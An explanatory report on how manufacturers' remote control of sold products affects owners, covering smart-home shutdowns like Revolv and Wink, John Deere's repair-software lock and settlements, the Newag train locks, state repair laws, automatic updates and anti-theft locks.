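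Under these terms Amazon could not have deleted the Orwell novels without its customers' consent or an official order. A publisher that objected to a pirated edition would have to go to court, as it would with printed copies on people's shelves. The exceptions are fairly easy to defend, since few readers would want to keep a book that carries a virus. But the settlement left Amazon technically able to delete books, and Amazon is the first to judge what is "reasonably necessary". FindLaw adds that the promise does not cover third-party applications on the Kindle.

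### Nest turns off the Revolv hub

From September 2013, Revolv sold a $299 home automation hub, a box that let one phone app control light bulbs, locks, thermostats and speakers from different makers. According to *FTC's Revolv investigation* (Perzanowski, 2016), it came with a "lifetime subscription". Nest bought the company in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept its servers running. In late February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and its app would stop working on May 15.

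The Revolv hubs had no defect, but they depended on an online service. Without it, owners could no longer use the hub to switch their devices on and off together, or to trigger them by time of day or the owner's location. Owners still had their bulbs and locks, which came from other makers, but they needed another way to control them from one place. According to a note on the Revolv website, the one-year warranty had expired for every hub.

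Nest said, in an explanation reprinted by The Next Web, that Revolv's technology had become part of Nest's own platform for connected devices, so it could no longer spend resources on the old service. The decision drew little attention until April 4, when Arlo Gilbert, the head of a medical app company who used his hub for his lights and music system, attacked it in an online post. According to Fortune (2016), Nest replied that it had given 75 days' notice and would settle compensation case by case. Perzanowski writes that Nest was offering full refunds within a couple of weeks.

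The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated, and in a letter to Nest that July, the FTC (2016) said its staff had been concerned that reasonable buyers would not expect the company to make their hubs unusable. Staff also worried that the shutdown would cause substantial injury that buyers could not reasonably avoid, which is part of the legal test for an unfair business practice. They closed the case without action, citing the small number of hubs sold and Nest's refunds, but said this did not mean Nest had complied with the law. The letter is not a ruling, and it is unclear what the agency would have done if Nest had refused to pay. But it suggests that a company can't count on its license terms or an expired warranty to protect it when it disables a product.

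### Wink's monthly fee

Wink made home hubs that cost $70 and $100, and printed "no monthly fees or subscriptions" on the box of the first one. On May 6, 2020, it gave customers a week to start paying about $5 a month. Consumer Reports writes that under the original terms, hubs would stop working completely if their owners did not pay. After protests, Wink postponed the deadline to July 27. Wink (2020) said that under the new terms, people who did not pay could still control some lights, plugs and locks from inside the home.

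Wink customers who relied on the promise on the box lost remote control, voice assistants and the ability to add devices. They also lost software updates, including any security fixes, which would leave their hubs less secure. Wink kept some devices available, which showed that shutting those devices down completely had never been technically necessary.

Wink's terms of service let it interrupt the service "with or without prior notice for any reason or no reason". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports called the change a bait and switch, because people had relied on what the box said when they chose the product. The FTC's letter to Nest cited a case that seems to fit Wink better than it fits Revolv. In 1986 the agency found that the pest control company Orkin had acted unfairly by raising a renewal fee that its contracts had fixed for as long as customers kept renewing. Wink, however, had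 reserved the right in its contract to change almost anything.

Owners could leave Wink, but doing so was expensive. Matthew Eccles, a customer in Utah, estimated that he had spent more than $1,300 on Wink products and compatible devices. A hub from another company cost $30 to $250, and owners had to reconnect every device by hand. Those who stayed and paid were no longer protected from price rises, and Wink raised the fee to $5.99 in 2024.

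Paying customers still depended on Wink's servers. During an outage of its core systems, the company warned that local control might fail if the hub or home network lost power, and advised anyone logged out of the app not to sign in until the servers were back.

### Shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

On October 25, 2025, Google, which now runs the Nest brand, ended support for Nest thermostats introduced in 2011, 2012 and 2014. According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, owners can no longer check or adjust these thermostats from a phone, and an emergency shutoff that worked with Nest's smoke alarms no longer runs. The dial on the wall still works, and existing schedules keep running. These owners lost much less than Revolv's did, mainly because Nest had built thermostats that could control the temperature on their own.

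The same notice says the old thermostats will "continue to report logs for issue diagnostics". Google stopped providing services and updates for the thermostats but can still collect some data from them. An owner who objects can presumably disconnect the thermostat from Wi-Fi without losing its schedules.

Google (2025) promised continued updates and support for newer models in both the Nest app and the Google Home app. But Slashdot's *Google Is Finally Retiring the Nest App Early Next Year* (2026) reports that Google will close the Nest app on January 25, 2027, and that owners will have to switch to Google Home for remote control. This is a small inconvenience compared with a shutdown, but it shows that a promise of support commits a company to little if it doesn't specify how long the support will last.

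Belkin announced in *Wemo Support Ending* that most products in its Wemo line of smart plugs and light switches would stop responding to the Wemo app and third-party services after January 31, 2026. Four models that communicate over Thread, a wireless standard for home devices, keep working through Apple's HomeKit system. According to 9to5Mac, Belkin last sold one of the affected plugs in November 2023, so a late buyer got little more than two years of app control. Only owners whose product was still under warranty on the shutdown date could ask for a partial refund, and 9to5Google found that this applied to very few products.

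MobileSyrup's *Ecobee to end Switch+ smart light switch features, offers compensation* (2026) reports that the thermostat maker ecobee will end the smart features of its Switch+ light switch in 2027 and compensate owners.

### Can buyers find out how long support will last?

In September and October 2024, FTC staff acted as shoppers and tried to find out how long 184 connected products would receive software support. They chose the products, which covered 64 categories from toothbrushes to video doorbells, using recommendations from PCMag and Consumer Reports and a general web search. For each product, they spent up to three minutes on the maker's product page and up to three more on a Google search.

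The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of 184 product pages, or 88.6 percent, gave no support period or end date. The Google search found neither for 124 products. Based on both sets of counts, a shopper who tried both methods would have found no answer for 120 products, or about 65 percent.

Some of the answers were also unreliable. A few pages used phrases such as "lifetime technical support" without defining "lifetime". One maker promised lifetime support on a product page but stated elsewhere on its site that security updates had ended in 2021. For 30 products, the maker had published the information on its own site but left it off the product page.

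The staff chose not to open manuals, warranties or terms of service, so some makers may have disclosed more than the study found. The sample came from lists of recommended products, so it doesn't represent the whole market well, including cheap devices from little-known brands. The study also measured what companies disclose, not how long they provide updates. The 2011 Nest thermostat got 14 years of support, longer than many buyers would expect. But a buyer who can't find the support period can't tell a product that will last 14 years from one that will last two. The staff argued that hiding the support period may be deceptive, and may break warranty law if a product costs more than $15 and has a written warranty.

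### 61,500 abandoned apps

*When Apps Outlive Vendors*, a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examines what happens after support ends for companion apps, the phone apps people use to control connected devices. The researchers used a language model to search the descriptions of about 4.1 million Android apps in a research archive, and identified 95,058 companion apps. They counted an app as abandoned if Google's app store no longer offered it in March 2025 or if it had received no update for two years. By this definition, 61,500 of the companion apps, or 65 percent, were abandoned, including 54,886 that had disappeared from the store.

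That share does not mean that 65 percent of connected devices have lost support. The researchers checked 100 of the apps the language model had picked and found that 33 were not companion apps. Some companies had also replaced an old app with a new one. In two older collections of companion apps, the researchers found 12 abandoned apps with more than 100 million installs each, from companies such as Huawei, Google and Sony. The companies seemed to have dropped most of these for similar strategic reasons.

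The paper's most prominent finding is that 73.6 percent of the abandoned apps contain a software component with a known security flaw. This is weak evidence that abandonment makes apps dangerous. The researchers matched components to flaws largely by name, and 52.5 percent of the matches they checked by hand were wrong. Using the same analysis, they also found matches in 69.8 percent of 500 popular apps that still received updates. Outdated encryption was more common in the maintained apps (17 percent) than in the abandoned ones (8.4 percent).

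Abandoned and maintained apps differed much more in where they send data. The researchers used a tool to trace the paths that sensitive information, such as location or device identifiers, takes through an app's code to an internet address. In abandoned apps, 40.8 percent of the distinct destinations were unreachable, on a blocklist or under new ownership, compared with 0.4 percent in maintained apps. The tracing was wrong about 19 percent of the time, which is too little to explain the gap. The tool found such paths in only 1,444 of the abandoned apps, or 2.3 percent, though it may have missed some because it read the code without running the apps.

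A dead address is dangerous because someone else can take it over. Suppose a company that made smart plugs goes out of business and stops paying for its web address. Anyone can then register that address and get a valid security certificate for it. Unless the app has an extra check for the company's own certificate, it will accept the new server and start sending it reports, which may include when each plug switches on, whether the front door is locked, and household members' email addresses. Whoever runs the server could then work out when nobody is home. The paper presents this as a scenario and reports no actual victims. The researchers could read ownership records for about 250 of the addresses they sampled, and 5.6 percent of those had changed owners.

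### Why companies stop

Running costs are the easiest reason to understand. A company is paid once for a hub but has to pay for the server as long as the customer uses it. Wink said it had relied entirely on hardware sales to fund cloud services, development and support for more than 4 million connected devices, and that it refused to cover the gap by selling customers' data. If this is true, the fee was arguably more honest than some alternatives. But Wink had chosen the price and printed the promise on the box, so the dispute is mainly about who should pay when a company underestimates how long people will keep its product. Wink's customers had little information for judging that risk.

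Companies also cite a device's age. Google said that the early hardware made its oldest thermostats increasingly hard to update. iDrop News' *Google Ending Support for 1st and 2nd Gen Nest Thermostats* quotes an email in which Google also said it could not move them to its new server platform. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, but they are plausible for a device designed in 2011 and much less plausible for a plug that was on sale in late 2023. Belkin's reason, according to Techlicious, was to focus on other parts of its business, much as Nest had wanted its staff to work on its own platform.

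Companies can also argue that it's irresponsible to leave an old device online. Intruders keep finding flaws after the maker has stopped fixing them, and the owner may never hear about them. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* cites an earlier study that found more than 2 million devices still in use after their makers had ended support, nearly 300,000 of them five years later. So an owner who wants a company to keep an old device running may be putting the household at risk, and sometimes other people too, because intruders could hijack the device and use it to attack them over the internet.

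This argument applies to devices that stay connected, but an owner can disconnect a thermostat that works offline. Updates can also do damage. The paper reports that people who avoid automatic updates often do so because earlier ones went badly, and that "update" is among the most frequent words in negative reviews of apps for connected devices. But once a company abandons an app, its users can no longer choose to install a fix when they need one.

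### Ways of ending support

Companies have several ways to end support, and they leave owners with very different things.

| Way of ending support | What the owner keeps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refund and shutdown | The purchase price, or part of it | The owner has to replace the device and set everything up again |
| Offline mode | Functions that run inside the home | No more security fixes |
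| Release of the code | Potentially everything, if others maintain it | Few owners can install or check the software themselves |
| Bricking without compensation | Hardware that no longer does its job | The owner bears the whole loss |

Refunds vary widely. Revolv's first customers got back the full price after more than two years of use, which is generous. Google offered American owners $130 off a new $280 thermostat, which helped only those who bought from Google again. This resembles Shankar's model, in which a company retires old units to sell new ones, although devices more than a decade old are a weak example of it. Even a full refund for a hub would have covered only a small part of what Eccles had spent on the system around it. Expecting to pay refunds also gives a company a reason to keep its servers running longer.

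An offline mode usually preserves more value for the owner than a refund, but it works only if the maker designed for it years earlier. Nest's thermostat had a dial and stored its own schedules. Belkin's four surviving models could use a wireless standard that did not depend on Belkin. A hub that sends every command through a distant server stops working when that server shuts down.

Releasing the code lets other people take over the maker's work. If a device accepts only signed updates, the maker would also have to send a last update that lets each owner add their own key. Shirvani and Ghasemshirazi (2024), in *Towards Sustainable IoT*, suggest that several organizations share responsibility for issuing updates from the start, so that another can take over when the maker leaves. They concede that owners may hesitate to trust a stranger with a device in their home.

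Bricking a device has one advantage over leaving it partly working: a device that no longer connects to anything can't leak data or be hijacked. But owners who want that protection can usually get it by unplugging the device. A company that is closing down can also cheaply reduce the danger for everyone who keeps using its products by continuing to pay for the web addresses its apps contact.

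## How do software locks decide who may repair a machine?

Owners of hubs and thermostats suffer when a company abandons the product, but repair disputes usually involve companies that still support the machine, sell parts for it, and want a say in who installs them. A farmer can own a tractor outright, buy the right part and install it correctly, and still have a tractor that won't work until the maker's software approves the repair.

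### Replacing one part on a combine

Suppose a controller fails on Dale's combine harvester during the wheat harvest. A controller, or electronic control unit, is a small computer that runs one part of a machine, such as the engine. The controllers in a combine constantly exchange messages. Dale is invented, but his repair follows what farmers and the US government described in lawsuits against Deere & Company, which makes John Deere machines.

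When the controller stops responding, the screen in the cab shows a fault code and the engine loses power. Dale orders the same controller from a dealer and swaps it in with a wrench. If the part were purely mechanical, he would be finished. But the new controller lacks the software for his particular combine, so the other controllers can't work with it and the fault code stays. Somebody has to plug in a laptop running Deere's repair program. The program checks that its user has permission, reads the combine's serial number, installs the matching software, calibrates the new part and clears the code. Then the combine runs normally again.

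This is parts pairing, in which software keeps a replacement part from working fully until the maker's tool approves it. Some of the process is ordinary setup, since a controller with another model's settings could run the engine badly. The dispute is over who may do it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the government alleged that Deere gave its dealers a full version of its Service ADVISOR program and offered everyone else a weaker one that could not reprogram controllers, had limited diagnostic functions, and gave no access to Deere's database of known problems and fixes. Dale could use the weaker version to investigate the fault, but he would have to wait for a dealer's technician to finish the repair while his wheat stood in the field.

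### The government's case against Deere

The FTC sued Deere in January 2025, and five states joined the case: Illinois, Minnesota, Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin. In the amended complaint, the FTC (2025) and the states alleged that Deere's practices raised farmers' repair costs and caused delays, which matter most at planting and harvest. They accused Deere of monopolizing what they called restricted repairs, which nobody can complete without the full program. They also cited internal documents in which, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Deere treated its restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

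Deere denied the allegations and asked the judge, Iain Johnston, to rule for it before any trial. It argued, among other things, that it could not monopolize repairs because its dealers, which are separate businesses, carry them out. Johnston refused in June 2025, reasoning that Deere decides who gets the program and so controls who can enter the market. He also wrote that even if some farmers know about the restrictions when they buy, they may not appreciate what the restrictions will cost them over a machine's lifetime. Buyers of smart home products have a similar problem when they can't find out how long support will last.

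Johnston ruled only that the allegations, if true, would support a case. Deere later settled without admitting them, so no court has decided whether it broke the law.

FTC commissioners disagreed about the timing of the lawsuit. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against suing because he thought it would disrupt settlement talks that were under way. As chairman, he approved the settlement 18 months later.

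### The $99 million class settlement

Farmers had sued Deere in 2022, before the government did. Theirs was a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, Deere reached an agreement with them on April 6, 2026. It would pay $99 million, plus interest, to people who had paid its dealers to repair large farm machines since January 2018, and give farmers and independent mechanics access to its digital repair tools for ten years.

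*John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of news reports, quotes an estimate from court documents that the $99 million settlement equals 26 to 53 percent of what Deere's customers overpaid, compared with a typical 5 to 15 percent. *John Deere Settlement* (Farm Action, 2026), a guide by a campaign group that opposes the terms, reports that attorneys may receive up to $45 million from the fund and that litigation expenses may take another $6 million. If the court approves both maximums, about $48 million will be left before the cost of running the scheme, or roughly 13 to 25 percent of the estimated overpayment.

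The class has more than 200,000 members, so $48 million would come to about $240 each. Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner for farmers' right to repair, estimated $395 by assuming lower legal costs, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Actual payments may be larger than either average, because only people who file a claim by December 31, 2026 will be paid, and many probably won't file. Payments depend on how many hours of dealers' labor each farmer bought and don't count what farmers paid for parts.

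Farmers who do nothing get no money and still lose the right to sue Deere over the same conduct. Farmers had until December 4 to leave the class and keep that right. *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement* (Koons, 2026) reports Cade's complaint that they had to choose without knowing their own repair hours or how many people would share the fund.

Deere and the plaintiffs' lawyers can reply that the money is the smaller part of the deal, since the settlement's website values the improved access to repair tools at between $293.9 million and $648 million. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, filed an objection to the settlement. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that Judge Johnston, who is also hearing this case, found no obvious reason to doubt that the agreement was fair.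 He gave it preliminary approval and will hold a hearing on January 19, 2027 before deciding whether to make it final.

### What Deere promised the FTC

The government's settlement followed on July 8, 2026. It pays farmers nothing, but it does not affect their own lawsuits, and it describes Deere's duties in more detail. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer every owner and independent mechanic in the United States repair tools equivalent to those it gives its dealers. The order lists 27 functions, several of which would have solved Dale's problem. He could have replaced a controller, installed its software, calibrated it and cleared the fault codes. He could also have reset electronic locks that interfere with a repair and restarted an engine that had shut down over an emissions fault.

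Deere must make most of these functions available at once and the rest by the end of 2026. The later group includes reprogramming in "offline mode", which matters in fields without a signal. Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. The order lasts ten years, and a court can extend it if Deere breaks it.

Deere can charge for the tools on "fair and reasonable terms". The order sets no price limit but lists seven factors for judging a price, including what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. 404 Media considers this much better than the class settlement, which used the same phrase without defining it well. Deere and the class lawyers have since agreed that both settlements cover the same repair tools.

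A few gaps remain:

- Some Deere machines have engines from another manufacturer, which the order calls "Company A". Deere must make "reasonable best efforts" to get this company's permission to share functions such as reprogramming its controllers, but there is no deadline for getting it. Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement* (2026) describes this as a delay to controller functions in general, but the order limits it to Company A's controllers and software, in a limited number of models.
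- Deere can ask for more time on any of the access deadlines if it shows good cause.
- Deere has to share a new repair tool only once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. This lets Deere test a tool with some dealers first, but nothing limits how long a test can last. The order's definition of repair tools includes anything a machine needs to work fully, so a court might make Deere share an essential tool sooner.
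- Only the FTC and the states can ask the court to enforce the order. A farmer who thinks a price is unfair can complain to them, or to Deere.

The judge had not signed the order when Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* reported on the case after the July filing, and the FTC still listed the case as pending. The FTC notes that such an order has the force of law only once the judge approves it, and the ten-year period also starts then. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime, and it already sells a tool called Operations Center PRO Service that can reprogram controllers.

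Few farmers seem to use PRO Service, Deere's repair software. Tsai quotes a Wired report from September 2026 that it had about a thousand daily users after a year. Farmers don't need repair software every day, so daily users are a poor measure of demand, but Wired's reporter also thought Deere was struggling to make customers aware of the tool. Deere had signed voluntary agreements with farm groups in earlier years, but 404 Media reports that the promised tools were often unavailable, inferior to the dealers' versions or too expensive. The new order at least requires regular reports to the FTC and, once signed, exposes Deere to contempt of court if it doesn't comply.

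The order leaves the lock in Dale's combine in place. The repair program will still check who is using it, and Deere will still write the program and set its price, but Deere can no longer reserve it for dealers. When the order expires, Deere could restrict access again unless another law forbids it.

### When mechanics can buy the software

Carmakers already sell repair software to independent mechanics, so cars give some idea of how paid access works in practice. For *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent repair shops across the United States, checked carmakers' software prices, read the contracts that mechanics must accept, and mapped one brand's dealers. All three work for organizations that campaign for easier repair: iFixit (which also sells parts and tools), the US PIRG Education Fund, and FULU.

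In the survey, 88 percent of mechanics had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they lacked the necessary software or could not afford it. Mechanics estimated that a repair needing the carmaker's software took a median of 1.25 extra hours of buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. About one in five repairs at independent shops needs such software. Using these estimates in a national model, Wiens and colleagues calculated a total of 83 million extra hours a year, which they valued at $12 billion at typical shop rates.

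The totals work out to about 66 million such repairs a year at about $145 an hour. Customers pay that rate, which covers rent and profit as well as wages, and a mechanic can often do other work while a file downloads. Even if the software were free, mechanics would still spend some of that time connecting to the car and installing files. So $12 billion looks more like an upper estimate of the waste than a middle one. It also relies on mechanics' memories, and those with the worst experiences may have been more likely to answer.

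The 88 percent figure is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that the problem is common. But it counts a shop that turned away one car the same as a shop that turned away a hundred, so it is weak evidence of how much work shops lose. The report is least convincing when it links repair software to the 122 percent rise in car insurance prices since 2012, because many other things make claims more expensive, including higher prices for cars and medical care.

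Still, the survey suggests that access alone won't be enough for farmers. A car mechanic works on many brands, and each may require its own subscription, login and equipment. Wiens and colleagues propose that lawmakers cap the price at $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car. An independent tractor mechanic who works on several makes could face the same problem, even if each maker's price seems reasonable by itself.

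Parts pairing also affects used parts. According to *Closing Shop*, software can tie a component to a single car, so a working part from a scrapped car may not function in another. The owner then has to buy a new part even though a cheaper used one is available, and the maker may profit from the sale.

### The Polish trains that stopped

Deere's dealers and customers knew that the repair program existed and who had it, but train operators in Poland say they did not know their trains contained a lock. Railway Technology reports that in 2022 the Lower Silesian Railways had four Impuls trains that would not start. The Polish company Newag had built them, but the railway used an independent workshop, SPS, for maintenance. SPS could not find the cause, so it hired a group of security experts called Dragon Sector.

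Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an article for the Polish outlet OKO.press, reports that the trains' onboard computers contained instructions to lock the train under certain conditions. Some trains were set to lock inside particular areas, which covered the yards of independent workshops. Another condition was standing still for more than 21 days, as a train might during a long overhaul. One train, numbered 31WE-015, locked itself every year from November 21 to December 1 and again from December 21 to January 1. It had been due for maintenance at an independent yard in November 2021.

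Dragon Sector unlocked most of the affected trains by changing values in the memory that stores settings. It did not change the program, because a train with altered software would have needed a new safety certificate before carrying passengers. Train 31WE-015 stayed unrepaired because removing its lock, which depended on the date, would have meant changing the program.

The conditions Woźniak describes concern where a train has been and when, rather than which parts it contains, although Railway Technology compares the lock to parts pairing. The lock also did not need a connection, and Dragon Sector says that nobody can update the Impuls software over the internet or a mobile network. If its analysis is right, whoever wrote the program decided years in advance which workshops' customers would have trouble, and then had to do nothing more.

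Newag denies having put any such lock in its trains. It called the accusation "slander from our competition" and suggested that somebody else had tampered with the software. It also asked the railway regulator to consider taking the trains out of service, saying unknown hackers had interfered with them. A spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contains no such function.

SPS competes with Newag for maintenance work and paid for the analysis, which is a reason for caution. But Poland's national computer security team found the conclusions credible, and several railway companies had similar breakdowns. When Newag sued SPS and the Dragon Sector experts for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million) over copyright infringement, it stated that the experts had installed no modified software. If that is true, they can't have added the lock, which weakens Newag's own theory. A separate program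 in the cab displays showed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days. The lock used the same number, and it is hard to see why an outsider would have put it in both.

Newag's legal argument is based on the fact that Dragon Sector had no license to copy the program from the trains and translate it back into a form people can read, which it had to do to study the program. In an earlier case, Top System, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a lawful buyer may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag answers that Dragon Sector only changed a setting and so did not correct an error. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which setting to change without first studying the program.

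The first hearing took place in August 2024. Newag asked the court to hold the trial in private, and the judge refused. That ruling did not address the copyright claim or who wrote the lock.

### The makers' case

Manufacturers say they restrict repair tools for safety, emissions and security. Deere says it wants customers to repair their machines safely, and that the FTC settlement preserves its ability to support safety and innovation (Western Ag Network). A combine is heavy, has blades and is steered partly by computer, so a bad calibration could injure a worker who had no part in the repair.

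A more specific argument for restricting the full repair program concerns emissions. Modern diesel engines treat their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and when the treatment system fails, the engine's software cuts its power until somebody fixes it. Without that limit, owners would have little reason to pay for the repair. Someone with the full program can restore the power and might do so repeatedly without fixing anything. People can also reprogram an engine to increase its power beyond the factory setting, which may increase pollution and wear and leave the next owner with a damaged machine.

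Of the three arguments, security best justifies pairing. A stolen controller is worth little if it won't work in another machine, and a tool that disables an immobilizer is useful to a thief as well as a mechanic. Remote locks have also disabled Deere machines stolen from Ukraine.

All of these arguments are stronger against changing the maker's software than against installing it. When Dale pairs a new controller, he installs on the combine exactly the software Deere wrote for it. If the controller accepts only signed software, he can't alter the software, and Deere never has to share its private signing key. He may make a calibration mistake, but so may a dealer's technician, and the program guides both of them through the same steps.

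The settlements mostly follow this distinction. RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* reports that the class settlement still limits changes to the core software and factory performance settings. The FTC order allows an emissions restart only in connection with a repair. For security, the program checks its user's identity, and Deere may require an owner's consent before an independent mechanic works on a machine. A thief could still steal a login, but Deere accepted these checks, which suggests that it didn't need to exclude all farmers to manage these risks.

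Neither agreement offers much to farmers who want to change how their machines behave rather than restore them to normal operation, and Deere still decides what counts as normal.

The safety argument is much harder to make for the Polish trains. A train with a dangerous fault should stop wherever it is, and a lock that triggers when the train enters a competitor's yard protects nobody. Newag denies creating such a lock, so it has not defended one on safety grounds. It argues only that hacking a train is dangerous, a reasonable concern that Dragon Sector shared when it refused to alter the certified software.

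### State repair laws and their enforcement

American states have tried to settle these disputes by law. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) lists eight states with repair laws: Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington. *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), from Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair shops, adds Connecticut and Kansas, for a total of at least ten. Legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 further bills in 2026.

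The number of states with repair laws can mislead, because the laws cover different things. Colorado has three, for wheelchairs (2022), farm equipment (2023), and most other electronics (2024). The Kansas law applies only to equipment made for sale there from July 2027. The Texas law, which took effect in September 2026, gives manufacturers up to a year after a device first goes on sale to supply parts, tools and manuals. It also lets them require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part works, which is a form of parts pairing. A Texas repair shop may therefore gain the right to buy a part and still need the manufacturer's permission to make it work.

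States have barely begun to enforce their repair laws. Techdirt wrote in August 2026 that it had not seen a single state do so, although some of the laws were four or five years old. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the state attorney general can take a manufacturer to court, so a repair shop with a good case depends on that office to pursue it.

Private companies have more room to sue over repair restrictions in Colorado. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) describes three suits by Acme Revival, which connects owners of broken electronics with technicians. Acme accuses Toast (restaurant payment terminals), Owl Labs (meeting cameras) and Blackmagic Design (film equipment) of withholding parts, manuals or software. It says it has received hundreds of requests to fix Toast devices and could not complete some repairs because Toast failed or refused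 to supply what it needed. These are Acme's allegations, and it would profit from winning, but the cases will give courts their first chance to decide what the law requires.

### Repair exemptions to section 1201

A farmer in a state without a repair law may consider bypassing the lock. The Drive, which Tsai quotes, reports that some farmers resorted to hacking their machines' software to get them running again. Section 1201 generally forbids bypassing such locks, but the Librarian of Congress first exempted repairs to cars and tractors in 2015, and later rules added similar exemptions for many consumer devices.

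According to the Tech Care Association, the Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for repairing consumer devices in the current three-year round, and is taking comments on proposals for new exemptions until December 7, 2026. Renewal is easier than it used to be, but a repair business still can't be sure that what it does today will be legal in four years. European buyers have more certainty in one respect, because the Top System ruling doesn't expire.

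Dale could lawfully break the lock on his own combine to fix it, but anyone who sold him a program to do so could be breaking the law, because the ban on distributing bypass tools still applies.

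## When does remote control protect owners, and when does it endanger them?

Security was the manufacturers' best argument about repair, and it is also the best argument for letting companies keep a connection to the products they sell. Makers keep discovering flaws in devices after selling them, and somebody has to install the fixes. Owners who do this themselves must hear about the flaw, realize that it affects their device, and find time to deal with it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the new software with the old to find the flaw, so owners who wait may be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

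### How much faster are automatic updates?

Web browsers offer a good comparison because several companies updated similar products in different ways. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of the Swiss university ETH Zurich used Google's web server logs, which record the versions of visiting browsers, to compare how quickly users updated. Google's Chrome installed updates without asking. Firefox checked for updates automatically but involved the user in installing them, and Opera made users reinstall the whole program. Three weeks after a new version came out, 97 percent of Chrome users had it, compared with 85 percent for Firefox, 53 percent for Apple's Safari and 24 percent for Opera.

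The study was observational, and people who chose Chrome in 2009 may have been keener on new software than others. One of the researchers also worked for Google, which makes Chrome. But differences between users are unlikely to explain a gap between 97 and 24 percent. The study measured how many people had the newest version, which is strong evidence that automatic updates close security holes quickly, but it did not measure how many attacks they prevent. Firefox came fairly close to Chrome while still involving the user, though it left 15 percent of its users on an old version, compared with 3 percent for Chrome.

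Carmakers now send updates in much the same way. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that patching security holes quickly matters more than the convenience of new features, since a maker can send a fix to millions of cars overnight. Some farm machines, by contrast, may go decades without an update, according to the security firm NCC Group.

However, remote updates can spread a mistake as fast as a fix, and malicious software just as fast if an intruder gets into the maker's update system. Carscoops says a hacker is unlikely to be able to steer a car into a wall, and that an attacker stopping a whole fleet is a greater concern.

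### Do remote locks stop thieves?

The best evidence that remote control can protect owners comes from phones. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which keeps a wiped iPhone from working until somebody enters the owner's password. Prosecutors in New York and San Francisco, who were campaigning for such locks on all phones, published police figures for the six months before and after. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell 38 percent, while robberies of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock, rose 12 percent. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell 24 percent and thefts of Samsung devices rose 3 percent.

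The comparison with Samsung makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, because better policing should have reduced Samsung thefts too. But some thieves may have switched from iPhones to Samsungs, in which case the lock moved part of the crime to other victims. Samsung's growing popularity could also explain some of the rise in Samsung thefts, and the people who published the figures wanted the locks. The lock probably deterred a good number of iPhone thefts, but its effect on phone theft as a whole was smaller, and these figures can't show how much smaller.

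Apple runs the server behind Activation Lock, but owners can lift the lock with their password, so Apple rarely has to decide who should be able to use a phone. Owners can similarly control Ford's Start Inhibit themselves, although Ford's call center can also use it.

Some effective locks give a company no remote power. An immobilizer, for example, is an electronic check that keeps a car's engine off unless it recognizes the key, and it works without an account, a subscription or a connection to the manufacturer. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without one, and thieves learned from social media how to hotwire them. In *Hyundai & Kia Will Retrofit Millions of Cars with Free Anti-Theft Devices* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, blames the missing technology for a wave of thefts that led to some deaths. The companies have agreed to fit a metal sleeve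 around the ignition cylinder, which Ellison said could cost more than $500 million. According to *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles*, the offer covers cars from model years 2011 to 2022.

### The Texas dealer's former employee

A remote lock protects its owner only as long as nobody else can use it. In 2010 Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to people who could not otherwise get credit. According to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*, these buyers let the dealership install a device that could stop the car from starting and sound its horn if they missed payments.

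That February the dealership laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account. Police said he got back in with a colleague's password. According to a Wired report quoted by Schneier (2010) in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, he allegedly began by looking up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically.

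*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), an Associated Press report, describes more than 100 drivers whose cars wouldn't start or whose horns wouldn't stop. Some missed work and lost pay, some had to call tow trucks, and others disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. The dealership at first suspected mechanical problems, though it had also noticed odd changes in its records. Police traced the activity to the former employee's computer and charged him with a felony. A dealership official said the man probably thought it was a harmless prank.

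James Krueger, chief executive of PayTeck, which made the system, objected to the word "hacker" because the man had used a valid login. In F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck’s System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010), Krueger said this was the system's only breach and that hundreds of thousands of the devices were in service. That is a good record if it is complete, but a company notices more than a hundred honking cars much more easily than it notices one employee quietly disabling the car of somebody he dislikes.

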